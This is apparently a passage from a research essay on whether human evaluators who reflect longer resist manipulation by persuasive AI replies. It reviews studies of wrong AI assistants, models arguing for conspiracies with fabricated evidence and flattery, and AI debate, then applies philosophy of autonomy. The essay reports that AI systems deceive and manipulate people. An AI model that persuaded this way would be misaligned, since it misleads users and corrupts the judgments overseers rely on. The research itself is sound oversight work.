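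The result is consistent with the experiments with deadlines. A person who has only six seconds may fail to use something she knows. Once she has had time to use it, more effort won't help unless she learns something new. This would explain why rushing people reliably harms their judgment, while encouraging them to reflect improves it so little.

Thinking harder corrects mistakes like the ten-cent answer to the bat-and-ball problem, which people already know enough to catch. They make more of these mistakes when they hurry and slightly fewer when they are paid for correct answers.

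The gun-ban problem is different because solving it requires a method that most people do not think of. Connor and colleagues used the same numbers in tables about a skin cream or a stricter immigration policy. Before seeing a table, their 746 participants had to research medical treatments or immigration online for about ten minutes, and a timer stopped them from moving on early. Some searched however they liked, and the rest used a website that pairs articles with rebuttals.

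Afterwards, only 43% read the table correctly. That is worse than guessing and close to the 41% in Kahan's original experiment, in which nobody did research. The two research tasks led to about the same accuracy, though given the margin of error, the rebuttal website could have been anywhere from 5 points worse to 9 points better.

This is weaker evidence against active reasoning than it looks. Connor and colleagues had no group that skipped the research, they ran out of money before recruiting half of the 1,600 participants they had planned, and some people reported that the rebuttal website broke down. The experiment does illustrate how easily an instruction to think can fail to prompt the reasoning a problem needs, since reading for ten minutes about whether modern medicine works does not teach people how to divide 223 by 298.

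Prompts may work better when they direct people to the choice in front of them. Connor and colleagues contrast their own result with an experiment by Scherer and others on a well-known probability problem. There, numerate people did better when they had to give reasons for each possible answer, including the one they would have rejected. The evaluator could similarly write the best case that the two medicines are unsafe together before she returns to her rating.

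Telling people about their own biases might also help. In *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories*, researchers showed some of their 1,026 participants how biased they were before giving them true and false political news. Those participants reported fewer false memories of events in the fake stories than a control group did. The study measured memories of events rather than judgments about whether claims were true, so this is only a hint. But it fits Isler and Yilmaz's results, in which people improved most when they learned what kind of mistake to look for.

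Correcting some mistakes requires a fact the evaluator lacks, such as how the body clears each medicine. Looking it up might take five minutes, whereas a larger bonus or a course on cognitive biases would not provide it.

The supervisor cannot always tell which of these problems he has, but asking for a specific piece of work can give him a clue. If she finds the error as soon as he asks her to state how the body clears each medicine, she had the knowledge and had not used it. If she can only repeat the mechanism in the reply, more time alone is unlikely to help her.

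### From seconds to an hour

The deadlines cut the time people had to judge headlines by a few seconds, and the compulsory wait added about ten seconds to each reasoning problem. The ten minutes of online research came before people had seen the question. Nobody in these experiments spent an hour on a single judgment.

Experiments timed in seconds can inform longer tasks in one respect, which is how the time people have compares with the time they would choose to take. A headline takes a few seconds to read, while a technical reply takes several minutes. An evaluator who has spent ten minutes at her own pace is therefore like the participants who had no deadline. The experiments suggest that she would have done worse with three minutes, but not that she will do better with sixty, and the compulsory wait gives some reason to expect that she won't.

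But an hour, unlike 20 seconds, also gives the evaluator time to check a calculation on paper or find an independent source, and either could correct a mistake that reflection alone would not. Her feelings can fade too. Isler and Yilmaz cite an experiment on a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People who waited 15 minutes before replying were less likely to refuse, possibly because their anger had died down. A fluent reply might likewise impress the evaluator less the next morning.

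Other slow changes could make her judgment worse. Tesser's experiments suggest that an attitude can strengthen while a person simply thinks about it. Someone who returns to a question over several days may also forget which of her reasons came from the reply and which she checked. A study that ends after a few seconds would miss both the fading and the strengthening, so the supervisor cannot use its results to judge which is more common.

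Psychologists keep to short tasks partly because the effects of longer ones take so many hours to measure. Suppose that evaluators approve 40% of false replies after ten minutes and would approve 35% after an hour. A researcher would need about 1,500 judgments of false replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every judgment were independent of the others. For the group with an hour, that would take 1,500 hours. The researcher would also need judgments of true replies, to check that people were not simply rejecting more of everything.

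An AI company already pays for this kind of work. It could mix replies with known errors into the ordinary workload, then randomly choose which ones evaluators review for longer and which they review with a specific question or a reference book. If an hour of review cut approval of false replies from 40% to 30%, about 350 judgments per group would be enough to detect the drop.

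## When an AI system supplies the arguments

People in the experiments on headlines and tables thought about material that stayed the same. A false headline contains a claim but no argument for it, so a reader who looks again can only compare the claim with what she already knows. An AI system can keep supplying arguments. Suppose the evaluator spends part of her hour questioning the system that wrote the reply about the two medicines. She asks whether the liver might have trouble clearing both at once. The system replies that different enzymes break them down, names the enzymes and adds that the usual doses are low. She now has an answer to her objection, which was a good one, but the answer may be false.

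If training has favoured arguments that hold up under careful scrutiny, a wrong answer could look better the longer a user inspects it, and each answer could also give the user a belief that supports the next one.

A false position has to conflict with the facts somewhere, and someone who keeps asking questions may find out where. If so, arguments for true answers should persuade people more often than arguments for false ones, and people should learn to distrust a system that is usually wrong.

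### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a model of the Earth the same size. The questions were hard. Students in a trial run got 47% right, when guessing would get 50%.

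Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. They warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically about its claims.

Over the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether she changed it.

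The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. Their fifth question was one they had been unsure about, and the assistant argued for a false answer about half of the time. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had been right in all the earlier conversations, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong in all of them. The 128 students in the second experiment never learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. Whether the fifth argument was true had no reliable effect on persuasion in either experiment.

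Someone who is unsure has little reason to resist an argument, so the third experiment, with 420 students, used as its fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose which students got feedback. For about half of the students, they also replaced the conversation with a single line stating the assistant's answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

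| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One line, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One line, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Of the students who talked to the wrong assistant, 48% abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% for the right one, a difference that could be due to chance.

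Feedback made people much warier of the bad assistant. But it also made them trust the good one, and two thirds of them then followed it the first time it was wrong. Evaluators are in much the same position when they check a system that is usually right and sometimes learn that it was right.

The single line persuaded 17% of students overall and the conversations persuaded 42%, so simple deference to a computer explains less than half of the effect. The rest came from what the assistant said in the conversations.

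People did resist many of the false arguments. Among students who got no feedback in the third experiment, the assistant won 81% of disagreements in the first four conversations when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet the students who had heard only false arguments were no less willing to follow it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. An evaluator who catches an error in one reply may therefore be no more suspicious of the next.

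In the fourth experiment, some people had another participant as their adviser, and the others had GPT-5, a newer model. In the fifth conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between GPT-5's two rates is of borderline significance, and the data can't establish that it is smaller than the human gap.

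### What helped people resist

Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments and found that true arguments had an advantage only with people who were already confident. True and false arguments worked about equally well on someone who was 50% sure of her answer, but true arguments were about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed with someone who was 90% sure. Most of that gap arose because people who were confidently right were hard to persuade. True arguments persuaded people who were confidently wrong nearly as often as they persuaded people who were unsure.

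This suggests that confidence helps when it rests on knowledge a person can use against a bad argument. But it is a poor warning sign, because 45% of answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to consult AI systems about things they are unsure of, and there the truth had no advantage.

Some false answers were hard to defend against anyone. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, and models that had to argue for day five conceded 54% of the time. As with the bat and the ball, the question contains everything needed to check the answer. On 11 of the 30 questions, the models never conceded. A question about how the liver handles two drugs is probably like those, at least for an evaluator who can't look it up.

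In the first three experiments, participants filled in a questionnaire measuring ten traits, including need for cognition, a disposition to engage in effortful thinking. For each standard deviation that a person scored higher on need for cognition, the assistant was 3.9 percentage points less likely to persuade them. After the researchers corrected for testing ten traits, only need for cognition still predicted changes in confidence, and its association with switching answers became statistically borderline.

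Self-reported knowledge of physics, logic or probability made no such difference. People who claimed more expertise gave better answers at the start, but the assistant talked them out of those answers just as easily. Jones and colleagues conclude that willingness to think carefully may protect people better than expertise does. That goes a little far, because only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". The result is a reason for an employer not to rely on an evaluator's own opinion of her knowledge, but a trained pharmacologist might still do much better than a student who once took a course.

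The finding about need for cognition favours the lazy-thinking account, since people who like to think were harder to fool even when a capable persuader supplied the arguments. But the 3.9-point difference is small compared with the effect of feedback in the third experiment, which reduced the always-wrong assistant's success by 27 points. It is also a difference between people, and the researchers did not vary how long anyone thought, so they cannot say whether more time would have helped. In the first experiment, people used an average of 1.2 of their five minutes. The number of messages they exchanged had little or no relation to whether they gave in, which weakly suggests that talking for longer would not have protected them.

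Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the researchers forbade them to look anything up. Both conditions probably made them easier to persuade. An employer can pay evaluators for correct answers and let them look things up.

Jones and colleagues also had a model label the tactics in each conversation. The assistant succeeded more often when it flattered the participant, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant opened the conversation. It succeeded less often when it appealed to authority. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the differences, but an evaluator who notices that a system keeps praising her questions has some reason to slow down.

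### Arguing for and against conspiracies

The best-known experiment on AI persuasion gave a much more hopeful result. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64 on a hundred-point scale, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracies also fell.

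If people mainly used reasoning to defend what they already believed, two months of further thought should have undone much of the change in belief. The researchers concluded that many believers will change their minds when they see compelling enough evidence. A follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them.

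But the model in these conversations always argued against the conspiracy, so people may have responded to the truth of the evidence or to a fluent partner with a lot of facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by having models argue for either side.

Researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Fact-checks rated 91% of these theories false and 2% true. Each person rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. The table shows the average change in belief.

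| | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

By contrast, when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, the model argued against it in most conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

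When the models followed the researchers' instructions and could invent evidence, people on average moved towards whichever side the model took. They took an active part in the conversations, typically sending four or five messages and writing about 120 words. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. By the end of a conversation in which standard GPT-4o presented a lot of fabricated evidence, the participant was 99% confident and was calling for people to stand up to those in power.

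The truth did have some advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved their belief by 40 points or more in the model's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. After hearing a case against a theory, far fewer said they would share a post supporting it, but hearing a case in favour made little difference to what they would share. Perhaps they suspected that their new belief would not withstand other people's scrutiny. Evaluators might judge more carefully if they expect colleagues to read their judgments, though this experiment did not test that.

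How good an argument seemed was an unreliable guide. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against, and said they had learned more from the arguments for. In the combined data from all four experiments, the overall ratings leaned toward the arguments against.

Checking each statement would not be enough either. When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief by 4.6 points, often by selecting true facts that supported the wrong conclusion. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. If a system defended the reply about the medicines by truthfully saying that doctors often prescribe both drugs and that the leaflets mention no deaths, the evaluator could confirm both claims and still reach the wrong conclusion.

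Most of the people who had heard a case for a conspiracy changed their minds again before they left. They learned that the model had probably misled them, and a second model then rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. The person who feared aircraft trails ended at 10%. So a correction can reverse a newly planted belief. But the second model had the whole transcript and the instructions given to the first, and its rebuttal came within minutes. The supervisor in the medicine case doesn't know which claims are false, or even that any are. Costello and colleagues also had no group that thought again without a correction, so we don't know whether reflection alone would have removed any of the planted belief.

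These participants had chosen theories they were undecided about, and committed sceptics might have resisted more. An evaluator judging an unfamiliar reply is closer to these undecided participants than to a committed sceptic.

### When two systems argue

The supervisor could have a second AI system argue against the first instead of supplying a correction himself. He can do this even if he doesn't know the answer. Researchers call this method debate.

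Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge first called a claim true or false. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds while the judge asked questions. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, each lasting about 11 minutes.

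| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges, single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical judges, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points both for mainstream judges, who already trusted the science, and for sceptics. The improvements given in the paper's summary, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are debate's lead over the single adviser, and the second is not statistically reliable. The leads differ because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

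This is because when the single adviser was wrong and the judge had initially been right, the adviser talked mainstream judges out of their answer 61% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time. Perhaps people who doubt official accounts are also slower to believe a confident adviser. However, these percentages are based on a small number of cases, and the overall difference in accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance.

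These results are some evidence against motivated System 2 reasoning. If judges had reasoned mainly to defend their side, they could have sided with whichever debater agreed with them, and debate would have left them about as accurate as before. The results also suggest that people can tell better arguments from worse ones when they hear both.

Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among judges who had been right but not very confident, 12% ended up wrong after a debate, compared with 41% after talking to a single adviser. Debate was less good at correcting mistakes. Among judges who had been confidently wrong, a third corrected themselves after a debate and 42% after talking to a single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. So if the evaluator is already sure of her approval, a debate might well fail to change her mind, and she would have done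 better to hear one before she became sure.

Nobody in this experiment reconsidered alone, so Rahman and colleagues can't show how much of the seven-point gain came from hearing two sides and how much from having a second chance to answer. The debaters also had relevant sources to cite, and they were equally capable because they were copies of one model. Debate might work less well if the system defending a false reply were much more capable than its opponent, or if no source contained the answer. Even under these conditions, judges were wrong about 30% of the time after the debate.

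### Why researchers need to test people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, called for experiments of this kind. They argued that methods such as debate depend on facts about human rationality, emotion and bias that researchers can learn only by testing people. They wanted this work to start before better machines were available. Much AI safety research in 2019 used simple tasks such as video games, and Irving and Askell expected some problems to appear only when people discussed difficult, value-laden questions in ordinary language. Language models can now hold those discussions, so researchers can run the experiments with AI persuaders.

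Testing other models as judges would be cheaper than testing people, and researchers can switch a model's reasoning on and off, which they cannot do with a person. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to talk one another out of correct answers to exam questions. When the targeted model reasoned step by step before replying, it abandoned the correct answer less often, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The reduction was 10.4 points when it could also see the persuader's reasoning.

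This seemingly good news for the supervisor may not apply to his evaluator. Every model in the comparison started with the right answer, so the experiment could not distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. A model that ignored every argument would have scored perfectly, even though it would also have ignored every correction. The models could presumably draw on the knowledge that had produced their right answers, whereas the evaluator started with a wrong approval. Also, a model with its reasoning switched off answers almost immediately, so the experiment is more like the ones with deadlines than like an extra hour of thought.

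Models also have odd weaknesses as judges. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that a message persuaded models 46% of the time on its own and 66% when it came with the persuader's reasoning. Random text of the same length worked nearly as well as the reasoning (62%), and repeating the conclusion over and over worked slightly better (71%). A person would hardly find a page of random characters convincing, although length might impress her in other ways.

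In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared models with people more directly. They asked ordinary language models to play a person another model was trying to persuade, then had a separate model score how human each exchange looked. Exchanges with real people scored 80 out of 100, and those with models playing people scored 65. A model is an imperfect judge of what looks human, but the result supports Irving and Askell's view that researchers need to study actual people.

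### Preparing people, and giving them time

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to make people better judges of AI persuasion. Some participants took a tutorial in which they played a language model going through its training, including the stage where human ratings shape its answers. Others watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 then interacted with a model that tried to get money from them or steer them towards a particular hotel. The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%.

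However, a smaller share of people were persuaded in every scenario, including one in which the model asked for donations to a real children's charity. This could be a change in response bias, in which case an evaluator who took the tutorial might reject more good answers along with the bad ones.

The style of an AI system's advice may also affect how much people think. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged 40 claims and could ask for advice in one of eight styles. Advice that led them through the reasoning step by step was among the most helpful for accuracy, and was also associated with deeper reflection. Each style covered a different set of only five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims. The researchers had written the step-by-step advice to lead to the right answer. A system could lay out the steps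 to a wrong answer just as clearly, and a reader who followed them carefully would be reflecting in the way the system's training had favoured.

None of these experiments varied how long people had to think. Sabouri and colleagues recorded how long people took, but those who took longer may differ from those who answered quickly, or may have faced harder claims.

The closest evidence on timing comes from Moore and colleagues, who asked people to rate their agreement with a statement after every message from GPT-5. The statements were mostly matters of opinion, such as whether social media makes people stupid. About half of the participants hardly changed their ratings. The others shifted by 44 points on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved part of the way back.

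If the evaluator responds in the same way, the reply will have had most of its effect on her judgment before her supervisor offers her the hour. The drift back is more encouraging, since it suggests that a first impression can weaken even while the persuader is still talking. But these conversations usually ended after four messages from the model, too soon to tell whether the drift would continue over an hour or whether new arguments would reverse it.

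## What surviving reflection shows about a judgment

Suppose the evaluator still approves the reply about the two medicines after the hour is over. Her supervisor wants to treat this second approval as her considered view, and therefore as free of manipulation. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what makes an attitude a person's own, and their disagreement bears on whether that inference is sound.

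He has a respectable reason to accept the approval, since every alternative also depends on somebody's reflection. If he relies on experts or a reference book, someone still has to judge whether they deserve trust. Rejecting considered judgments is also risky, because an employer who can declare that an approval is not really the evaluator's own can ignore any approval he dislikes. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) describes a similar worry that an overly demanding theory of autonomy ends up justifying paternalism. He proposes treating people as autonomous unless someone has a specific reason to challenge this.

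### Standing behind an attitude

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of how reflection makes an attitude one's own. People have desires about their desires. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, retells Frankfurt's example of a willing addict, who could not resist his drug if he tried but is glad to want it. The addict endorses the desire that moves him, so Frankfurt counts it as his own. An addict who hates the craving may not be responsible in the same way for acting on it.

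Frankfurt holds that if a person is wholeheartedly behind what he wants, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his moral responsibility is concerned (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). By analogy, the evaluator's approval would be her own if she stands behind it after thinking it over, whatever led her to it.

Critics reply that manipulation can reach the endorsement too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that a manipulated person's judgments about her own desires may be as tainted as the desires. Checking those judgments would take further judgments, which might also be tainted, and so on without end. Frankfurt tried to stop this regress by appealing to a person's decisive commitment, and later to her satisfaction with her motives, which the encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes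 as an absence of restlessness or resistance. That may be enough for a theory of responsibility, but it doesn't help the supervisor much, since a persuasive false reply would also leave his evaluator satisfied.

### The same mind with a different past

Alfred Mele, one of Frankfurt's main critics, imagines an exceptionally nice person who has worked hard to become that way. Overnight, and without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and she acts on them the next morning. If she reflects, she may well approve of what she is doing, because she now judges it by the new values. Mele argues that she is not responsible for her actions, and that a person's history therefore matters to whether they are responsible.

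Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, discusses two people who have exactly the same beliefs, values and abilities. One acquired them in the ordinary way, and the other had them implanted by brainwashers. Any test based only on their present minds must give the same result for both.

The same could happen with two evaluators who both believe that the liver clears the medicines by separate routes. One learned this from an outdated textbook written in good faith, and the other from months of reading a system's replies, which training had selected for winning approval. If their beliefs are otherwise alike, an hour of thinking alone will affect them in the same way, and the supervisor won't be able to tell from the results which evaluator the system manipulated.

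Talbert defends Frankfurt's side with another of Mele's characters, Beth, whom manipulators turn into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if Beth then maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because her action expresses real ill will wherever that ill will came from. He may be right about blame, but the supervisor wants to know whether an approval is good evidence about two medicines. The approval's origin matters for that, because manipulation can make it unreliable evidence even if the reasoning that follows is sound.

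Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, tried to make a desire's history part of the test. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions. The first is that the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. The second is that her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. The third is that her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

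Christman wrote mainly about preferences and left open whether his model fits beliefs, but it is easy to apply to the evaluator. If she had watched the system's training discard correct replies because people found them less convincing, she might well have resisted believing the reply it kept.

Quante quotes a later version, from 2009, in which a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on how she came to hold it. The reflection would have to take place under a variety of conditions and without distorting influences. Alienation here means more than mild regret, since she would have to feel and judge that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

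Weimer doubts that this solves the problem, because the person's response to her history still depends on her present mind. Manipulators can make the implanted values so central that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom questions them. For example, if a system has taught an evaluator that published lists of drug interactions are overcautious, she may hear exactly how she came to believe this and conclude that the system taught her well.

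Christman himself objects to a similar proposal in his notes, because conditioning could be strong enough to make a person endorse a desire even after learning its source. He adds that someone can manipulate a person's whole life into coherence, not just a few desires. To guard against this, he requires that nothing distort the reflection. That is reasonable as part of a definition, but the supervisor can't use it as a test, because he would already have to know how far the manipulation had reached to tell whether anything had distorted the evaluator's reflection.

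Mele's remedy is to examine the past directly. In his view, people are not responsible for an action if three things are true. First, their long-held values, for which they were responsible, ruled out even wanting to do it. Second, recent manipulation without their consent reversed those values. Third, the manipulation left them with no basis for acting otherwise except what it had put there. An investigator could check much of this without relying on the person's reflection. But these conditions apply to sudden reversals, and the evaluator had no earlier opinion of the medicines to reverse.

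Accounts of autonomy have more trouble with gradual influence. Pérez de Calleja argues in *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) that none of the main accounts can explain why people lack autonomy when subtle indoctrination leads them to adopt views that they reflectively endorse. The paper proposes adding a condition about the person's emotional state and emotional dependence on others.

### Reflection that depends on its path

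A defender of reflective endorsement could reply that an hour is too short, and that with all the relevant information and unlimited time, the evaluator would surely find out how the liver handles the two medicines.

For a question like hers, this is plausible. But what people believe early on affects what they look at next. If she begins with a good list of drug interactions, she will read the system's reply with suspicion, but she may never open such a list if she reads the system's complaints about them first. The order would not matter if she eventually read everything, remembered it all and weighed it without bias. People forget things and stop when they feel satisfied, so two honest people can start with the same question, reach opposite answers and each stand by their own.

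This is a greater problem for questions of value. When two people disagree about medicines, the facts show that at least one of them is wrong. But if two altruists read a book and only one becomes an egoist, there may be no independent fact to show which of them went wrong. The new egoist will probably also approve of having read the book.

Some evidence suggests that the order in which cases are presented affects even professional philosophers' reflection on them. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe their earlier study of philosophers' judgments about moral puzzles. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Philosophers who read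 about the footbridge first were more likely to judge the two actions equally good or bad than those who read about it second.

The order of the cases also seemed to influence which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, such as whether it is worse to cause a death as a means to an end than as a side effect. It affected some principles and not others, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman call this evidence tentative. If the effect is real, it is a problem for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments of cases until they fit. The arbitrary order in which someone sees cases could influence their judgment of one case, then their principles, and then their judgment of every later case to which they apply those principles.

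### What survival does to the odds

These arguments show that a manipulated judgment can survive reflection, but not how often this happens. Suppose an evaluator gave 1,000 approvals, and manipulation produced 200 of them (20%). The other 800 are called sound here, which means only that nobody manipulated them. Some may still be mistaken. The evaluator then reconsiders all 1,000, and the table shows three possible results.

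| Approvals that reflection overturns | Manipulated approvals left | Sound approvals left | Manipulated share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of manipulated, 10% of sound | 100 | 720 | 12% |
| 10% of both | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| 5% of manipulated, 20% of sound | 190 | 640 | 23% |

If reflection overturns half of the manipulated approvals and few of the sound ones, surviving it is evidence that an approval is sound. If it overturns both at the same rate, the supervisor has used 1,000 hours and knows no more about the surviving approvals than before. At the rates in the last row, an approval that survives is more likely to come from manipulation than one nobody has reconsidered.

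In general, let $m$ be the share of manipulated judgments that a procedure overturns and $s$ the share of sound ones. If there are $M$ manipulated judgments and $S$ sound ones, then

$$\frac{M_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{after}}} = \frac{M_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{1-m}{1-s}$$

The ratio falls only if $m$ is greater than $s$, so a useful procedure has to overturn manipulated judgments more often than sound ones. Changing many minds or catching many errors is not enough.

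Even a good procedure leaves a lot of doubt. To reduce the manipulated share from 20% to 5% while overturning 10% of sound approvals, reflection would have to overturn about 81% of the manipulated ones. A second hour of reflection would probably catch a smaller fraction of the manipulated approvals than the first, because the ones that remain are those the evaluator could not see through. Even if it again overturned half of them and a tenth of the sound ones, the manipulated share would fall only from 12% to 7%.

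A withdrawn approval can be more informative than one that survives. With the rates in the first row, 100 of the 180 withdrawn approvals (56%) are manipulated. An employer who sees an approval withdrawn should perhaps recheck the evaluator's other approvals of similar replies.

In Weimer's case of two people with identical minds, $m$ and $s$ are equal because reflection affects both people in the same way. Most real manipulation is less thorough and leaves the person with some beliefs that conflict with the planted judgment, so reflection has a chance of undoing it. But $m$ can also be lower than $s$. Someone who wants to plant a judgment has a reason to supply arguments for it, while a person with a correct opinion may have forgotten where she got it and give it up at the first objection.

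Carro and colleagues found something like this when panels of similar language models discussed a question. Models that began in the minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than models that began in the minority with a wrong answer corrected it, even though the correct models had reported more confidence. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

### Four ways to spend the hour

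The supervisor can leave the evaluator to think alone, give her independent information, tell her how the judgment came about, or have someone argue against it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later experiment is a good test of thinking alone, because its questions have no agreed answers. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Besides trolley problems, they read about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. The wording should make no difference, so if randomly assigned groups answer differently, it must have influenced some of them.

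Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question. The instructions encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, which is close to a hint about the manipulation. Yet the delay did not reduce the effects of wording or order. Philosophers were as susceptible as other participants, including those who claimed expertise on these issues or said their opinions had been stable beforehand. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the order effects among philosophers.

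Fifteen seconds is much shorter than an hour, and these participants reflected before giving their first answer rather than reconsidering one. Still, the result agrees with that of Isler and Yilmaz, whose participants solved no more problems when they had to wait. Neither experiment gives the supervisor much reason to think that time alone overturns manipulated judgments more often than sound ones.

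Independent information should do better in principle, because it can conflict with the evaluator's beliefs even when those beliefs are consistent with each other. The evidence for this is indirect, because the feedback and point-by-point rebuttals that helped people against false AI arguments came from someone who already knew what was wrong. A reference book that the evaluator has to find, understand and trust is a weaker remedy, and it may not help at all if its publisher used the same AI system to write it.

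Telling her how the judgment came about would put Christman's idea into practice, but the disclosure has to be specific. Suppose the supervisor explains that training favours replies that evaluators approve. That applies equally to correct replies, which evaluators also approve. If she responds by withdrawing 30% of all her approvals, she will discard 240 sound ones, and the manipulated share of the rest will still be 20%. General warnings also failed to increase the share of swapped identifications that eyewitnesses eventually caught. It would be more useful to tell her that an earlier draft of this reply mentioned a shared route through the liver and that the system removed it after evaluators objected, but this is possible only if someone kept a record of the change.

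Having someone argue the other side has the most direct support, though the evidence is not strong. Carro and colleagues asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

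The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Debate must therefore have overturned at least 28% of the wrong answers, and a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones unless nearly everyone changed their mind. But the group started below the score expected from guessing. If all 92 had guessed again, about 46 would have been right, and 53 is not far enough above 46 to rule out luck.

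Carro and colleagues also tested whether debating one question improved people's answers to a related one, as it should if debate corrects the background beliefs that support an error. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase too could easily be due to chance. An evaluator might therefore stop approving of one reply after a debate but keep the beliefs that will lead her to approve the next.

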